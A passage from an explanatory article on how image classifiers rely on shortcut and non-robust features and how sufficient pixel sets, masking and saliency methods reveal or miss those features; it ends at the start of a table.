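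In Alavi's model, however, the background's weight never changes. Pictures with a wrong background used to get the right label only because the object supported it, and removing the object's influence removes that support. The figures are consistent with this. After the resampling, accuracy was about 33% when only the background was wrong and 31% when both cues were wrong, close to the 29% measured with both cues wrong before the resampling. The background may have been this influential all along, with the object hiding its effect. But a real network is not linear, and resampling also leaves fewer training pictures, which can weaken what the network learns about the cars. *MiMu* (2025), which studies multiple shortcuts in transformers, another kind of network, describes the interactions between shortcuts as unknown.

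Under either interpretation, someone who had first examined a picture with a helpful object beside the car would have badly underestimated how much the background matters. Removing known shortcuts doesn't prove that the rest are harmless, either. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that a network may turn to shortcuts that nobody has identified.

### The watermark on the cartons

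UrbanCars is artificial, but Li and colleagues found a comparable case in ImageNet. Many training photographs in the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that a domain name or timestamp often appears in the bottom right corner as well, so a classifier could use more than one shortcut for this class.

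To measure the effect, Li and colleagues overlaid a transparent watermark on every photograph in ImageNet's validation set. The watermark repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut", so a network could not benefit from recognising a factory's name. A ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, from 48% to about 88%. None of the original cartons in the set had a watermark, so the network had recognised about half of them from the box or its surroundings. As with image A, an accurate explanation of how the network classified an unmarked carton would leave out the watermark.

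The evidence that shortcuts interact is weaker here than in UrbanCars. When the researchers retrained a network's last layer on pictures with altered textures, the watermark's benefit for cartons rose from 30 points to 36. But the test set has only 50 cartons, so the difference amounts to three photographs. The car and carton experiments also tested features the researchers already suspected, so they show that a class can have several decision features, but not that it has dozens.

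### Features that people do not notice

People can point to a watermark or a cow once they know that it matters. Ilyas and colleagues give a formal definition of features for which this may be impossible. Let the two classes be $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and scale each feature $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, so that

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] > 0 .$$

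It is *robustly useful* if the correlation survives the most damaging change $\delta$ from some permitted set, such as changes too small to see:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\big] > 0 .$$

A *non-robust feature* is useful, but a small change to the image can reverse its relation to the label.

Their experiment with relabelled pictures shows how much a network can learn from such features. In one version, the researchers chose the new labels at random, so the visible content of a picture was almost useless for predicting its label. A network trained on these pictures still classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that visible features could still help a little in this version. In a stricter version, they gave all pictures of a class the same wrong label, as if every dog were labelled "cat".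 Relying on visible features would then have lowered the network's score on ordinary photographs. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

They conclude that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as the network relies on such features. Methods that force an explanation to look natural may hide these features.

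Other researchers dispute parts of this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, because if they were, one would expect networks to learn good general representations from them alone. That objection matters less here, because a pattern can be a decision feature even if it is useless for other purposes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes altered pictures that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network's weights. So an invisible change that fools a network does not by itself show that the network has learned an invisible feature. The relabelling experiment is better evidence, because what the new network learned also worked on ordinary pictures.

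### The dispute over texture and shape

Researchers have also disagreed about which visible features matter most. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classify mainly by texture, whereas people classify mainly by shape. They used style transfer to make pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. A network's *shape bias* is $n_s/(n_s+n_t)$, where $n_s$ is the number of these pictures it labels by shape and $n_t$ is the number it labels by texture. This "cue-conflict" test became the standard one.

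Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that the transferred textures include colours and pieces of outline, and fill the background as well as the object. The human participants chose their answers from buttons with silhouettes on them, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

Their own test weakens one kind of feature at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. They disrupted shape by cutting pictures into tiles and shuffling them, using 9 tiles for an object's overall outline and 36 for its local parts. They reduced texture by smoothing surfaces with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same pictures into 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the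 unaltered pictures.

| | 9 tiles | 36 tiles | Smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training was fairly accurate on images with smoothed textures but misclassified most images cut into 36 tiles. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance.

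Conflict and suppression tests can disagree because a conflict test shows which of two features has more influence when they indicate different classes, while a suppression test shows whether the network can classify correctly without one of them. Suppose a network gives texture a weight of 3 and shape a weight of 2. In a cue-conflict picture, it always chooses the class that matches the texture, so its shape bias is zero. In an ordinary picture, the two features are redundant because both indicate the correct class. If someone removes the texture, the shape still indicates that class and nothing indicates another, so the network labels the picture correctly without the feature it weights more heavily.

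Suppression has weaknesses too. Burgert and colleagues measured that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape, which biased the comparison against shape. They acknowledge that no filter isolates a feature perfectly and that shuffling creates artificial edges. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that suppression does not fully account for fine-grained texture.

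Kim and colleagues are more critical of the cue-conflict test because a network that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures gets the same shape-bias score as one that recognises 8% and 2%. When they tested convolutional networks with all of ImageNet's classes as possible answers, the networks' answers matched the shape in only 4% of the cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. The standard score is therefore based largely on pictures in which the networks recognise neither the shape nor the texture. Researchers still use the design. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used a version with small images and again found that ordinary networks favoured texture.

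The claim that convolutional networks are *inherently* biased towards texture now looks doubtful. Both experiments are compatible with the narrower claim that older networks depend more than people do on small local patterns, whether one calls these texture or local shape. The features that networks depend on also vary with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images more on texture.

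### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and can relate each patch to all the others. In the suppression test, an ordinary vision transformer performed much like a ResNet-50 with modern training, so this design alone does not make a network process images as people do. CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text, came closest to the human results.

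Li and colleagues found that CLIP models still used the watermark shortcut. The watermark raised their accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points, compared with 34 points for two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. The researchers also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of web images used to train some CLIP models, so a much larger training set can contain the same shortcut. More data can also reduce reliance on one feature while increasing it on another. A vision transformer first trained on 3.6 billion pictures gained less accuracy from the watermark than one trained only on ImageNet, but it lost 10.4 points when the background changed, while the ImageNet model lost 5.4.

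The evidence for other findings comes from smaller or older networks. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the multi-view model on ResNets with tiny photographs, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, and the detailed UrbanCars results come from a ResNet-50. None of these studies examined the large multimodal models of 2026, so it is uncertain whether separately trained models of that size would still learn different subsets of features.

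## Sufficient, necessary and complete parts of one image

Deleting one feature at a time from image Z doesn't change the label, because either the watermark or the bird is enough to keep it. Deleting combinations of features is more thorough. It shows which small parts of an image keep the label when everything else is gone, and which parts must be removed to change it.

### Definitions and the masking value

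Write $f(I)$ for the label that a classifier gives to image $I$. Choose a set of pixels $S$, and let $I_S$ be the image in which the pixels in $S$ keep their values and all others take a *masking value*, such as black. Let $I_{-S}$ be the reverse, with only the pixels in $S$ masked. Then

$$S \text{ is sufficient if } f(I_S) = f(I), \qquad S \text{ is necessary if } f(I_{-S}) \neq f(I).$$

A sufficient set is *minimal* if no smaller set inside it is sufficient, and minimal necessary sets are defined the same way. An image can have several minimal sets of different sizes, so a minimal set isn't always the smallest one. A *complete pixel set* is both sufficient and necessary, and no smaller set inside it is both. Kelly and Chockler derive these definitions from the theory of actual causality, which analyses whether one particular event caused another.

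In the robin classifier, the five properties can take the place of pixels, and masking a property removes it.

| | Image A (B, K, L) | Image Z (W, B, K, G, L) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient sets | {B, K} | {W}, {B, K}, {B, G} |
| Minimal necessary sets | {B}, {K} | {W, B}, {W, K, G} |
| Complete pixel sets | {B, K} | {W, B}, {W, K, G} |

To change the label of Z, one has to remove something from each of its three sufficient sets. This means removing the watermark, which is enough for the label by itself, and also either the breast or both the beak and the feeder. These two options are the necessary sets. Since both contain the watermark, both are also sufficient, and therefore complete.

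An explanation of Z that marks the watermark and the breast is thus "complete" in the technical sense, although it omits the beak and the feeder. The other complete set omits the breast. A single minimal sufficient set may omit even more, since {W} contains only one of the four decision features. Only the union of all the sets contains every decision feature, and only because Z happens to show them all. No search of image A could find the watermark, which is why some methods merge sufficient sets across the images of a class.

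The full list of three minimal sufficient sets for Z, read as alternatives, also gives the classifier's rule. Someone who had this list could predict the label of all 32 kinds of image, which the viewers who saw only the four marked features could not do.

These results depend on the masking value. Suppose the software fills masked areas with a reddish brown that the classifier counts as a red breast. Every masked version of A then counts as having a red breast, so the beak alone becomes sufficient. The breast disappears from the explanation, although the classifier would not label A "robin" without it. Common masking values are black, the average colour of the training pictures and a blurred copy of the image. Kelly and Chockler also allow another photograph as the background.

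### How many sufficient sets a photograph has

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) prove in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* that an image with $n$ pixels can have up to $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ minimal sufficient sets. An entirely green image reaches this limit if the classifier tests whether at least half the pixels are green. Even an image divided into only 49 parts can have up to about 63 trillion sets. The number for an ordinary photograph has to be found by experiment.

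Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set into a grid of 7 by 7 patches. They counted a combination of patches as sufficient if it led VGG, an older convolutional network, to give the original class at least 90% of its original probability. Testing all $2^{49}$ combinations was impossible, so they used beam search. The search begins with the patches that a saliency map ranks highest, adds one patch at a time, and keeps only the most promising combinations at each step. For 80% of the photographs, it found a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the picture.

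The paper reports an average of about two sufficient sets per photograph when the sets aren't allowed to share patches. But in its own breakdown, 79% of the photographs had one such set and 15% had two, which implies an average closer to 1.2. The search could also have missed some sets.

Chockler and colleagues object to the 90% criterion. If the network was unsure about the original picture, a combination of patches can meet the criterion even though another class gets a higher score. Their program, MultEX, requires the original class to score highest. It builds on ReX, which Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. ReX splits a picture into four parts, masks them in every combination, and records which combinations keep the label. It then splits the useful parts further, and repeats the process from different random divisions. It uses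 the results to rank pixels approximately by *responsibility*. A pixel has responsibility $1/k$ if the smallest minimal necessary set that contains it has $k$ members. ReX then adds pixels to a blank image in order of rank until the network gives the original label again.

In image Z, the watermark and the breast each have a responsibility of 1/2, the beak and the feeder each have 1/3, and the leaves have 0. The ranking therefore includes all four decision features. But if the tie between the watermark and the breast is broken by putting the watermark first, adding the watermark is enough to restore the label, so the explanation contains only the watermark.

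MultEX uses the same ranking to look for several sets. It uncovers a circular area at a random position, enlarges the circle if the label doesn't appear, and moves it towards pixels of higher responsibility if that fails too. Once the label appears, MultEX removes unneeded pixels from the circle. Chockler and colleagues ran it on 3,923 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 and did not allow the sets to overlap. The number of sets it found depended partly on how confident the network had to be. When each set had to reach 90% of the original confidence, MultEX found more than one set in 48% of the photographs, compared with 30% for the program of Shitole and colleagues. Without the confidence requirement, MultEX found more than one in 92%, and about 3.4 on average.

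The ban on overlap also hides features. On image Z, it would allow {W} and only one of the two sets that contain the breast, because those two overlap. Even a search designed to find more than one explanation would therefore miss either the beak or the feeder.

An example in the MultEX paper shows why finding additional sufficient sets is useful. A ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two of the sufficient sets contained part of the racket, but a third consisted of part of the player's shorts. The network was slightly more confident about this set (0.25) than about the other two (about 0.23).

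### Showing several sets to people

Many sufficient sets are hard to read together, so Shitole and colleagues arrange them in a *structured attention graph*. The top level shows up to three sufficient sets, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Each level below removes one more patch and shows the network's confidence for every resulting set. A large drop in confidence from one level to the next shows that the removed patch mattered in that combination.

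They tested the graphs on 60 engineering students in three groups. Each student saw ten photographs, each with two copies that had different parts hidden, and predicted which copy the classifier would score higher for the original class. This measures the ability that Mann associates with understanding, though only for altered versions of one picture. Students with a graph averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10. Those given an ordinary saliency map instead averaged 5.4 with the I-GOS method and 5.3 with Grad-CAM, hardly better than the 5 expected from guessing.

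The students with a graph could click on a copy to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it, so they may have looked up some answers without understanding much. Another 40 students used reduced versions. Those who had the graph without the highlighting did worse than students with the full version, but still significantly better than the saliency map groups. Those who had only the sufficient sets and the highlighting, without the levels below, also did worse than students with the full version. Seeing what happens when a patch is missing seems to help, though it adds reading time.

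### Sufficient sets that people cannot recognise

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) looked for sufficient sets of individual pixels and often found scattered dots rather than something recognisable like the player's shorts. They started with a full picture and repeatedly replaced one pixel with the average colour, each time choosing the pixel whose loss lowered the network's confidence least. On CIFAR-10's tiny photographs, three types of convolutional network needed on average less than 5% of the pixels, or about 50 out of 1,024, to give the original label with 99% confidence.

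Networks trained on full pictures were about as accurate when they received only the best 5% of the pixels. A ResNet-18 correctly classified 95.2% of full test pictures and 94.8% of the reduced ones, but only 10% when the 5% was random, which is no better than guessing. Four people identified 19.2% of the pictures reduced to their best pixels, compared with about 94% of full ones. Carter and colleagues call it *overinterpretation* when a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels without recognisable content.

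On ImageNet, tested with a faster method, the network Inception v3 needed on average 9% of a picture to reach 90% confidence. The sufficient pixels lay mainly on the edge of the plate and the table in a photograph of a pizza, and in the sky in pictures of traffic lights and street signs. Across 1,000 photographs, these pixels were concentrated along the borders.

Carter and colleagues tested whether such pixels are real evidence of the class or whether the network is overconfident on strange inputs. They trained new networks from scratch on the reduced CIFAR-10 pictures. A new ResNet-18 classified 95.0% of reduced test pictures correctly, but only 51.3% when the 5% of pixels kept in the training and test pictures were chosen at random. They conclude that the pixels contain patterns that predict the class.

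This experiment proves less than it seems to, because the old network's prediction determined which pixels were kept. The choice of pixels may therefore reveal that prediction, and a new network could learn to read it. Consistent with this, the new networks were almost exactly as accurate as the old ones. Random selection avoids this problem, and its 51.3% accuracy shows that even 5% of the pixels contain plenty of real information. It is unclear how much of the remaining 44 points comes from the photographs and how much from the selection.

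The sufficient sets of pixels also differed between networks. Carter and colleagues took the pixels that were sufficient for one ResNet-18 and gave them to a second, trained in the same way from different starting weights. The second network classified only 25.8% of the pictures correctly. An average of several networks needed larger sets of pixels than its members did. Both results fit Allen-Zhu and Li's account, in which separately trained networks rely on different features.

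Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, extended the comparison to 15 larger networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with one set per network and picture from ReX. The average set covered between 5% and 25% of the image. The smallest belonged to ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional design, and to EVA, a family of vision transformers with up to a billion weights. The largest belonged to the Inception family. To compare positions, they used the Dice coefficient,

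$$D(S,T) = \frac{2\,|S \cap T|}{|S| + |T|},$$

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixel in common. Between the best networks of the five families, it averaged only 0.14 to 0.30.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in set size. If one set covers 5.4% of a picture and another 23%, $D$ can't exceed about 0.38 even when the small set lies entirely inside the large one. But EVA and ConvNeXt have sets of similar size, and their $D$ was still only 0.29. A low value also doesn't prove that two networks use different features. {W} and {B, K} don't overlap, yet both are sufficient for the same classifier on the same picture. Giving one network's set to another, as Carter and colleagues did, is a better test.

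The two studies report opposite results for misclassified pictures. Carter and colleagues found smaller sufficient sets for these than for correctly classified pictures, and suggested that relying on few pixels leads to mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found larger sets, by about 2.6% of the image area. The studies used different pictures and networks, and only Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence. Until someone separates the effects of these differences, the size of a sufficient set is a poor warning sign for errors.

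### When more of the picture changes the label

A classifier is *monotonic* if, whenever a few pixels of a picture are enough for a label, adding more pixels from the same picture never changes that label. The robin classifier is monotonic because none of its features counts against the label. Kelly and Chockler show that real image classifiers are not. In their example, a ResNet-50 labels a photograph "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46. A small set of the photograph's pixels is sufficient for the same label, but adding at most 20 more of its pixels changes the label to "eft", a young newt.

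For a monotonic classifier, every sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. Otherwise, masking the necessary set would leave the sufficient one in view and the label would stay, so the masked set would not be necessary. This is why the necessary sets of image Z followed from its sufficient ones. The shortcut fails in a network that isn't monotonic, so one has to test sufficiency and necessity separately. Kelly and Chockler's program therefore adds pixels to a blank image in order of responsibility while masking the same pixels in the original. It stops once the classifier gives the label to the first image and no longer gives it to the second.

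The label a classifier gives an image after a complete set is masked can be informative. It relabeled the ladybug as a "leaf beetle". It relabeled a colobus monkey as a guenon, another kind of monkey, after the program masked part of the muzzle, so it had evidently used those pixels to tell the two species apart, not to tell monkeys from other things.

A sufficient set can also produce the label with very low confidence. In one example, the network's confidence in "washbasin" was 0.6 for the full photograph but only 0.04 for the minimal sufficient set, which was still the highest among 1,000 classes. The complete set reached 0.757, more than the full photograph, so something in the rest of the room lowered the confidence. To reproduce the original confidence, the program had to add pixels until it had 82% of the photograph. On average across three networks and three collections of pictures,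 a sufficient set took up about 4% of the image, while a complete set with the original confidence took up about 53%. Most of the pixels that affect the confidence therefore lie outside the small region that an explanation usually shows.

All these sets miss features that count against a class. A minimal sufficient set never includes one, since removing it would not change the label. Suppose the robin classifier never gave the label "robin" to a picture showing webbed feet. Even a list of every sufficient set from every picture labelled "robin" would then leave out webbed feet, although they are a decision feature. The pixels that changed the label from ladybug to newt are a less extreme case. They are present in the original photograph, but other pixels outweigh them there, and the sufficient set doesn't include them.

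### Requiring the label to hold for every filling

A stricter definition removes the dependence on a masking value. An *abductive explanation*, also called a prime implicant, is a minimal set $S$ such that

$$f(J) = f(I) \quad \text{for every image } J \text{ that agrees with } I \text{ on } S .$$

The pixels in $S$ must guarantee the label whatever values the other pixels take. Kelly and Chockler prove that this is equivalent to their definition of a sufficient set when the label must stay the same under every possible masking. They also define an intermediate version, in which the label must stay the same under every partial masking of the same picture. The ladybug's sufficient set fails even this weaker requirement.

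For images A and Z, the logical definition gives the same sufficient sets as before, because if the label "robin" survives the removal of a property, it also survives any other change to that property. The definition also corrects the error with the reddish-brown mask. The beak is no longer sufficient by itself, because some pictures have a beak and no breast.

The two definitions differ more for the label "not robin". A picture with a red breast and leaves but no watermark, beak or feeder gets this label. It keeps the label even when everything is masked, so the minimal sufficient set is empty and the explanation shows nothing. The logical definition treats an absence as a value that can be held fixed. Its only explanation is the absence of three decision features, the watermark, the beak *and* the feeder, because any one of them beside the red breast would have produced the label "robin".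 This works because someone has already listed the possible properties. If the inputs are pixels, the explanation is a set of colour values, and nobody could tell from those that a watermark was missing.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, note that sufficient and complete sets are also less helpful to doctors when a classifier labels a brain scan healthy, because masking can locate a tumour but not the absence of one. They instead make a small change to the healthy scan, using pixel values from the explanation of a similar diseased scan, so that the classifier labels it as having a tumour.

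Checking the logical guarantee takes a lot of computation. A colour picture of the usual size has about 150,000 values, usually with 256 levels each. If an explanation fixes 5% of them, there are about $256^{143{,}000}$ ways to fill in the rest, and the label has to stay the same for all of them. One filling might show a fire engine that covers everything except the robin's breast, so for a real network a logically sufficient set would probably include most of the picture. Kelly and Chockler prove that deciding whether a set is an explanation in this sense is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They add that the efficient methods need a monotonic or linear classifier, and conclude that the logical approach doesn't suit image classifiers. They offer a competing method, whose definitions are also co-NP-complete, but it gets results in seconds because it accepts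 approximately minimal sets. Other researchers have applied the logical definition to networks that classify by prototypes, which leave fewer inputs to consider.

Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, ask when a sufficient explanation in the strict sense exists. An example has none if all of it is part of another example with a different label. "Great" is a positive review and "not great" a negative one, so even the whole of the first review can't guarantee a positive label. Weinbauer and colleagues prove that every example has a sufficient explanation exactly when there are no such cases. They found some in nine of ten collections of molecules, proteins and text. Images of a fixed size avoid this problem because none is part of another. But the proof only guarantees that the whole image is a sufficient explanation of its label, and a user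 learns nothing from an explanation that marks every pixel.

The weaker requirement, which they call *deletion sufficiency*, is that the label stays the same when the rest of the example is deleted. They count the pixel sets of Carter and colleagues as an instance. The requirement applies only to parts of the example in question and guarantees nothing about other examples. It is trivial for classes such as "not robin", where deletions can never take an example out of the class, because every part of the example then passes the test, even an empty one.

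### Whether masked images are a fair test

A more basic worry about masking is that a network learns from ordinary photographs, and a picture with 95% of its pixels blank is unlike any of them. The network's response may show how it handles mostly blank pictures rather than which pixels led to the original's label. Kelly and colleagues concede, in their comparison of 15 networks, that virtually every masked picture ReX makes is unlike the training photographs.

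The type of mask appears to affect the result. When Shitole and colleagues replaced black patches with blurred ones, they could explain more photographs with the same number of patches. They suspect that the sharp edges of black patches create false contours that lower the score. A finding such as "a fifth of the picture is enough" therefore depends on the mask as well as the network. The search method also matters. In one of Carter and colleagues' networks for CIFAR-10, the important pixels gathered along the bottom edge only because of how the program resolved ties. Carter and colleagues correctly reply that every set is sufficient regardless of how it was found, but the effect of tie-breaking weakens any conclusion drawn from where the pixels lie.

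Defenders of masking have several replies. In their paper on ReX, Chockler and colleagues point out that a photograph with something in front of the main object is still a valid photograph. They argue from this that we can treat pixels as independent, because covering a cat's ear doesn't change its eye. This answers the worry about unfamiliar pictures only when the mask is small. People do photograph birds behind branches, but a large mask looks like a uniform sheet with a few holes in it, and people don't photograph birds behind those.

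Kelly and colleagues argue that the networks still respond sensibly to masked pictures. They cite earlier studies in which the sets from ReX nearly always lie on the object or overlap with it, which one wouldn't expect if the networks' outputs were arbitrary. The border pixels that Carter and colleagues found on ImageNet are a counterexample, although they came from a different search method and a different network.

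Another reply is to train networks on masked pictures. Carter and colleagues trained some networks on pictures with a random 20% of the pixels set to zero, and these networks needed larger sufficient sets than ordinary ones. The researchers believe that the missing pixels disrupted the meaningless patterns and forced the networks to rely on better ones. But the result would also be expected if the ordinary networks' very small sets were partly due to their not having been trained on masked pictures. In either case, retraining produces a new network, and an explanation of the new network need not apply to the old one.

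Masking shows directly that these pixels, on this background, produce this label. The objection applies only to the further claim that the same pixels are responsible for the label of the original photograph. If people can name the feature, they can test that claim without masks. Neuhaus and colleagues did so by collecting real photographs of bird feeders with no hummingbird in them. Testing the tennis player's shorts would require photographs of similar shorts with no racket in view. Fifty scattered pixels can't be tested this way, because nobody knows which other photographs contain the same pattern.

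## What a saliency map shows and omits

A sufficient set divides an image's pixels into those that together preserve the label and those that can be removed. A saliency map instead gives every pixel or region a number and displays the numbers as colours, so it can mark a beak as slightly important and a watermark as very important. The main methods for computing these numbers measure different things.

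### How the main methods work

The *gradient maps* of Baehrens, Simonyan and their colleagues show how fast the class score would change with each pixel's value. Two variants produce cleaner pictures. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass by setting negative gradients to zero wherever they reach a ReLU, a common unit that outputs zero for negative input. All gradient maps describe the effect of tiny changes, which can be a problem when the evidence for a class is strong. Once the score has reached a ceiling, a little more or less evidence barely changes it, so the gradient is close to zero. Researchers call this *saturation*.

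*Grad-CAM* starts from the last convolutional layer. That layer's output is a stack of small grids $A^1, A^2, \dots$, one per filter, and each grid records how strongly its filter responds at each place in the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get one weight per filter, then adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative totals with zero:

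$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

Software then enlarges the map to the size of the picture. In a ResNet-50 the grid has only 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, so the highlighted areas are blurry patches. The map also omits evidence against the class, because the negative totals are discarded.

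*Integrated gradients* is a remedy for saturation. It starts from a baseline image $I'$, usually black, moves towards the real image in small steps, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(I) = (I_i - I'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(I' + \alpha(I - I')\big)}{\partial I_i}\, d\alpha .$$

Near the baseline the score is still low, so the gradient there can respond to evidence that no longer affects the score at the original image. Integrated gradients then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a pixel that matches the baseline always gets zero. With a black baseline, the black pixels in a bird's eye get zero attribution even if the classifier uses them.

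*Occlusion* covers one region at a time and records how far the score drops. The result depends on the size of the region. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) gives the example of a bicycle, which people can still identify when any single pixel is missing but less easily when a whole wheel is. Adding up the importance of the wheel's pixels, each close to zero, would not give the importance of the wheel.

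LIME, the method in Fleisher's example, covers many regions at once. It splits the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and makes copies with random selections of patches greyed out (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, *Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). When LIME fits its linear equation, it gives more weight to copies closer to the original, using the formula $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. The equation includes a limited number of patches, ten in one of the paper's examples, and each patch's coefficient is its importance.

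*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the parts of an image and the payoff is the class score. Let $v(T)$ be the score when only the parts in $T$ are visible. If someone uncovers the parts one by one in a random order, each part changes the score by some amount when it appears. The average of that change over all possible orders is the part's Shapley value:

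$$\varphi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts. An exact calculation needs the score of every combination, so the widely used program SHAP approximates the values and, for photographs, covers pixels in groups.

### Additivity is not feature coverage

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are *additive*, meaning their attributions sum to the image's score minus the baseline's score. This property is usually called "completeness", which makes it sound as if an additive map omits nothing.

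The robin classifier provides a test. Gradients need inputs that can vary smoothly, so let each property be present to a degree between 0 and 1, and let the score be

$$S = 1 - (1-W)\big(1 - B\,[1-(1-K)(1-G)]\big).$$

When every property is either fully present or fully absent, this gives the same scores as the original rule. The baseline is an image with none of the properties. The table leaves out Grad-CAM because the toy has no convolutional layer.

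| Method | Image A | Image Z |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | B 1, K 1 | 0 for everything |
| Occlusion, one property at a time | B 1, K 1 | 0 for everything |
| Integrated gradients | B 1/2, K 1/2 | W 7/12, B 3/12, K 1/12, G 1/12 |
| Shapley values | B 1/2, K 1/2 | W 7/12, B 3/12, K 1/12, G 1/12 |
| Linear equation, as in LIME but unweighted | B 1/2, K 1/2 | W 10/16, B 6/16, K 2/16, G 2/16 |

The Shapley values for A sum to 1, which is the whole score, but they cover only two of the four decision features. The other two, the watermark and the feeder, are absent from both the image and the baseline, so they contributed nothing to this score.

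On Z the additive methods do well. The four decision features can appear in 24 orders, and the watermark raises the score in 14 of them: the 12 in which it comes first or second, and the 2 in which it comes third, after the beak and the feeder. The breast raises the score in 6 orders, and the beak and the feeder in 2 each. The gradient and occlusion give only zeros because, as before, the watermark and the bird are each enough to keep the score up without the other.

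Ribeiro and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment with product reviews. They trained classifiers that used at most ten features per review, so they knew which features an explanation should include. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. A procedure that removed one feature at a time did much worse on decision trees, because a single removal often left the prediction unchanged.

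One advantage of gradients is that they can respond to features an image lacks. Suppose a picture has a red breast and nothing else, and scores 0. Its gradient is 1 for the watermark, the beak and the feeder, because adding any of these would raise the score, and 0 for the breast. Integrated gradients gives 0 for every feature, and these values still add up to the correct total of 0. The gradient therefore reveals three features the classifier uses, even though the picture contains none of them. This works only because the inputs are named properties. Adding a watermark to a real photograph means changing thousands of pixels together by a large amount, whereas a gradient describes tiny changes to separate pixels.

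Shapley values also don't show how features combine. If the rule for image A had been "breast *or* beak" instead of "breast *and* beak", the values would still be 1/2 and 1/2, because in both cases two interchangeable properties share a score of 1. A *second-order* attribution, which gives a number to each pair of features, can distinguish the two rules. A simple version subtracts the scores with each feature alone from the score with both (the score with neither is 0 here). This gives $1-0-0=1$ for "and" and $1-1-1=-1$ for "or".

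Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, argue for second-order attributions on these grounds. They trained networks on artificial data in which logical combinations of the inputs determine the class, so they could work out which inputs were relevant. They report that every saliency method they analysed misses some of the necessary information in some scenarios. In earlier work with the same kind of data, many of the methods also assigned importance to irrelevant inputs. They point out that people who evaluate saliency maps seldom specify whether a map should mark a smallest set of inputs sufficient for the class or every relevant input. For Z, the first kind of map would mark only the watermark, and the second would mark all four decision features.

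### Two impossibility results

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no saliency map can meet two reasonable demands at once. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning the space of possible images divides into regions, and within each region the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, $S = w \cdot I + b$. The first demand is that images in the same region get the same map, because the same formula applies to them. The second is that one can calculate the score from the map and the image together. Additivity is the usual way to meet this second demand.

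The proof compares how many numbers each side contains. If an image has $D$ values, the formula for a region contains $D$ weights and one constant, but the map contains only $D$ numbers. Some different formulas must therefore share a map, and nobody can recover both formulas' scores from it. (This sets aside contrived maps that pack two numbers into one.)

Their example has two inputs. The score is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are greater than 1. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, gives these attributions:

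| Point | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
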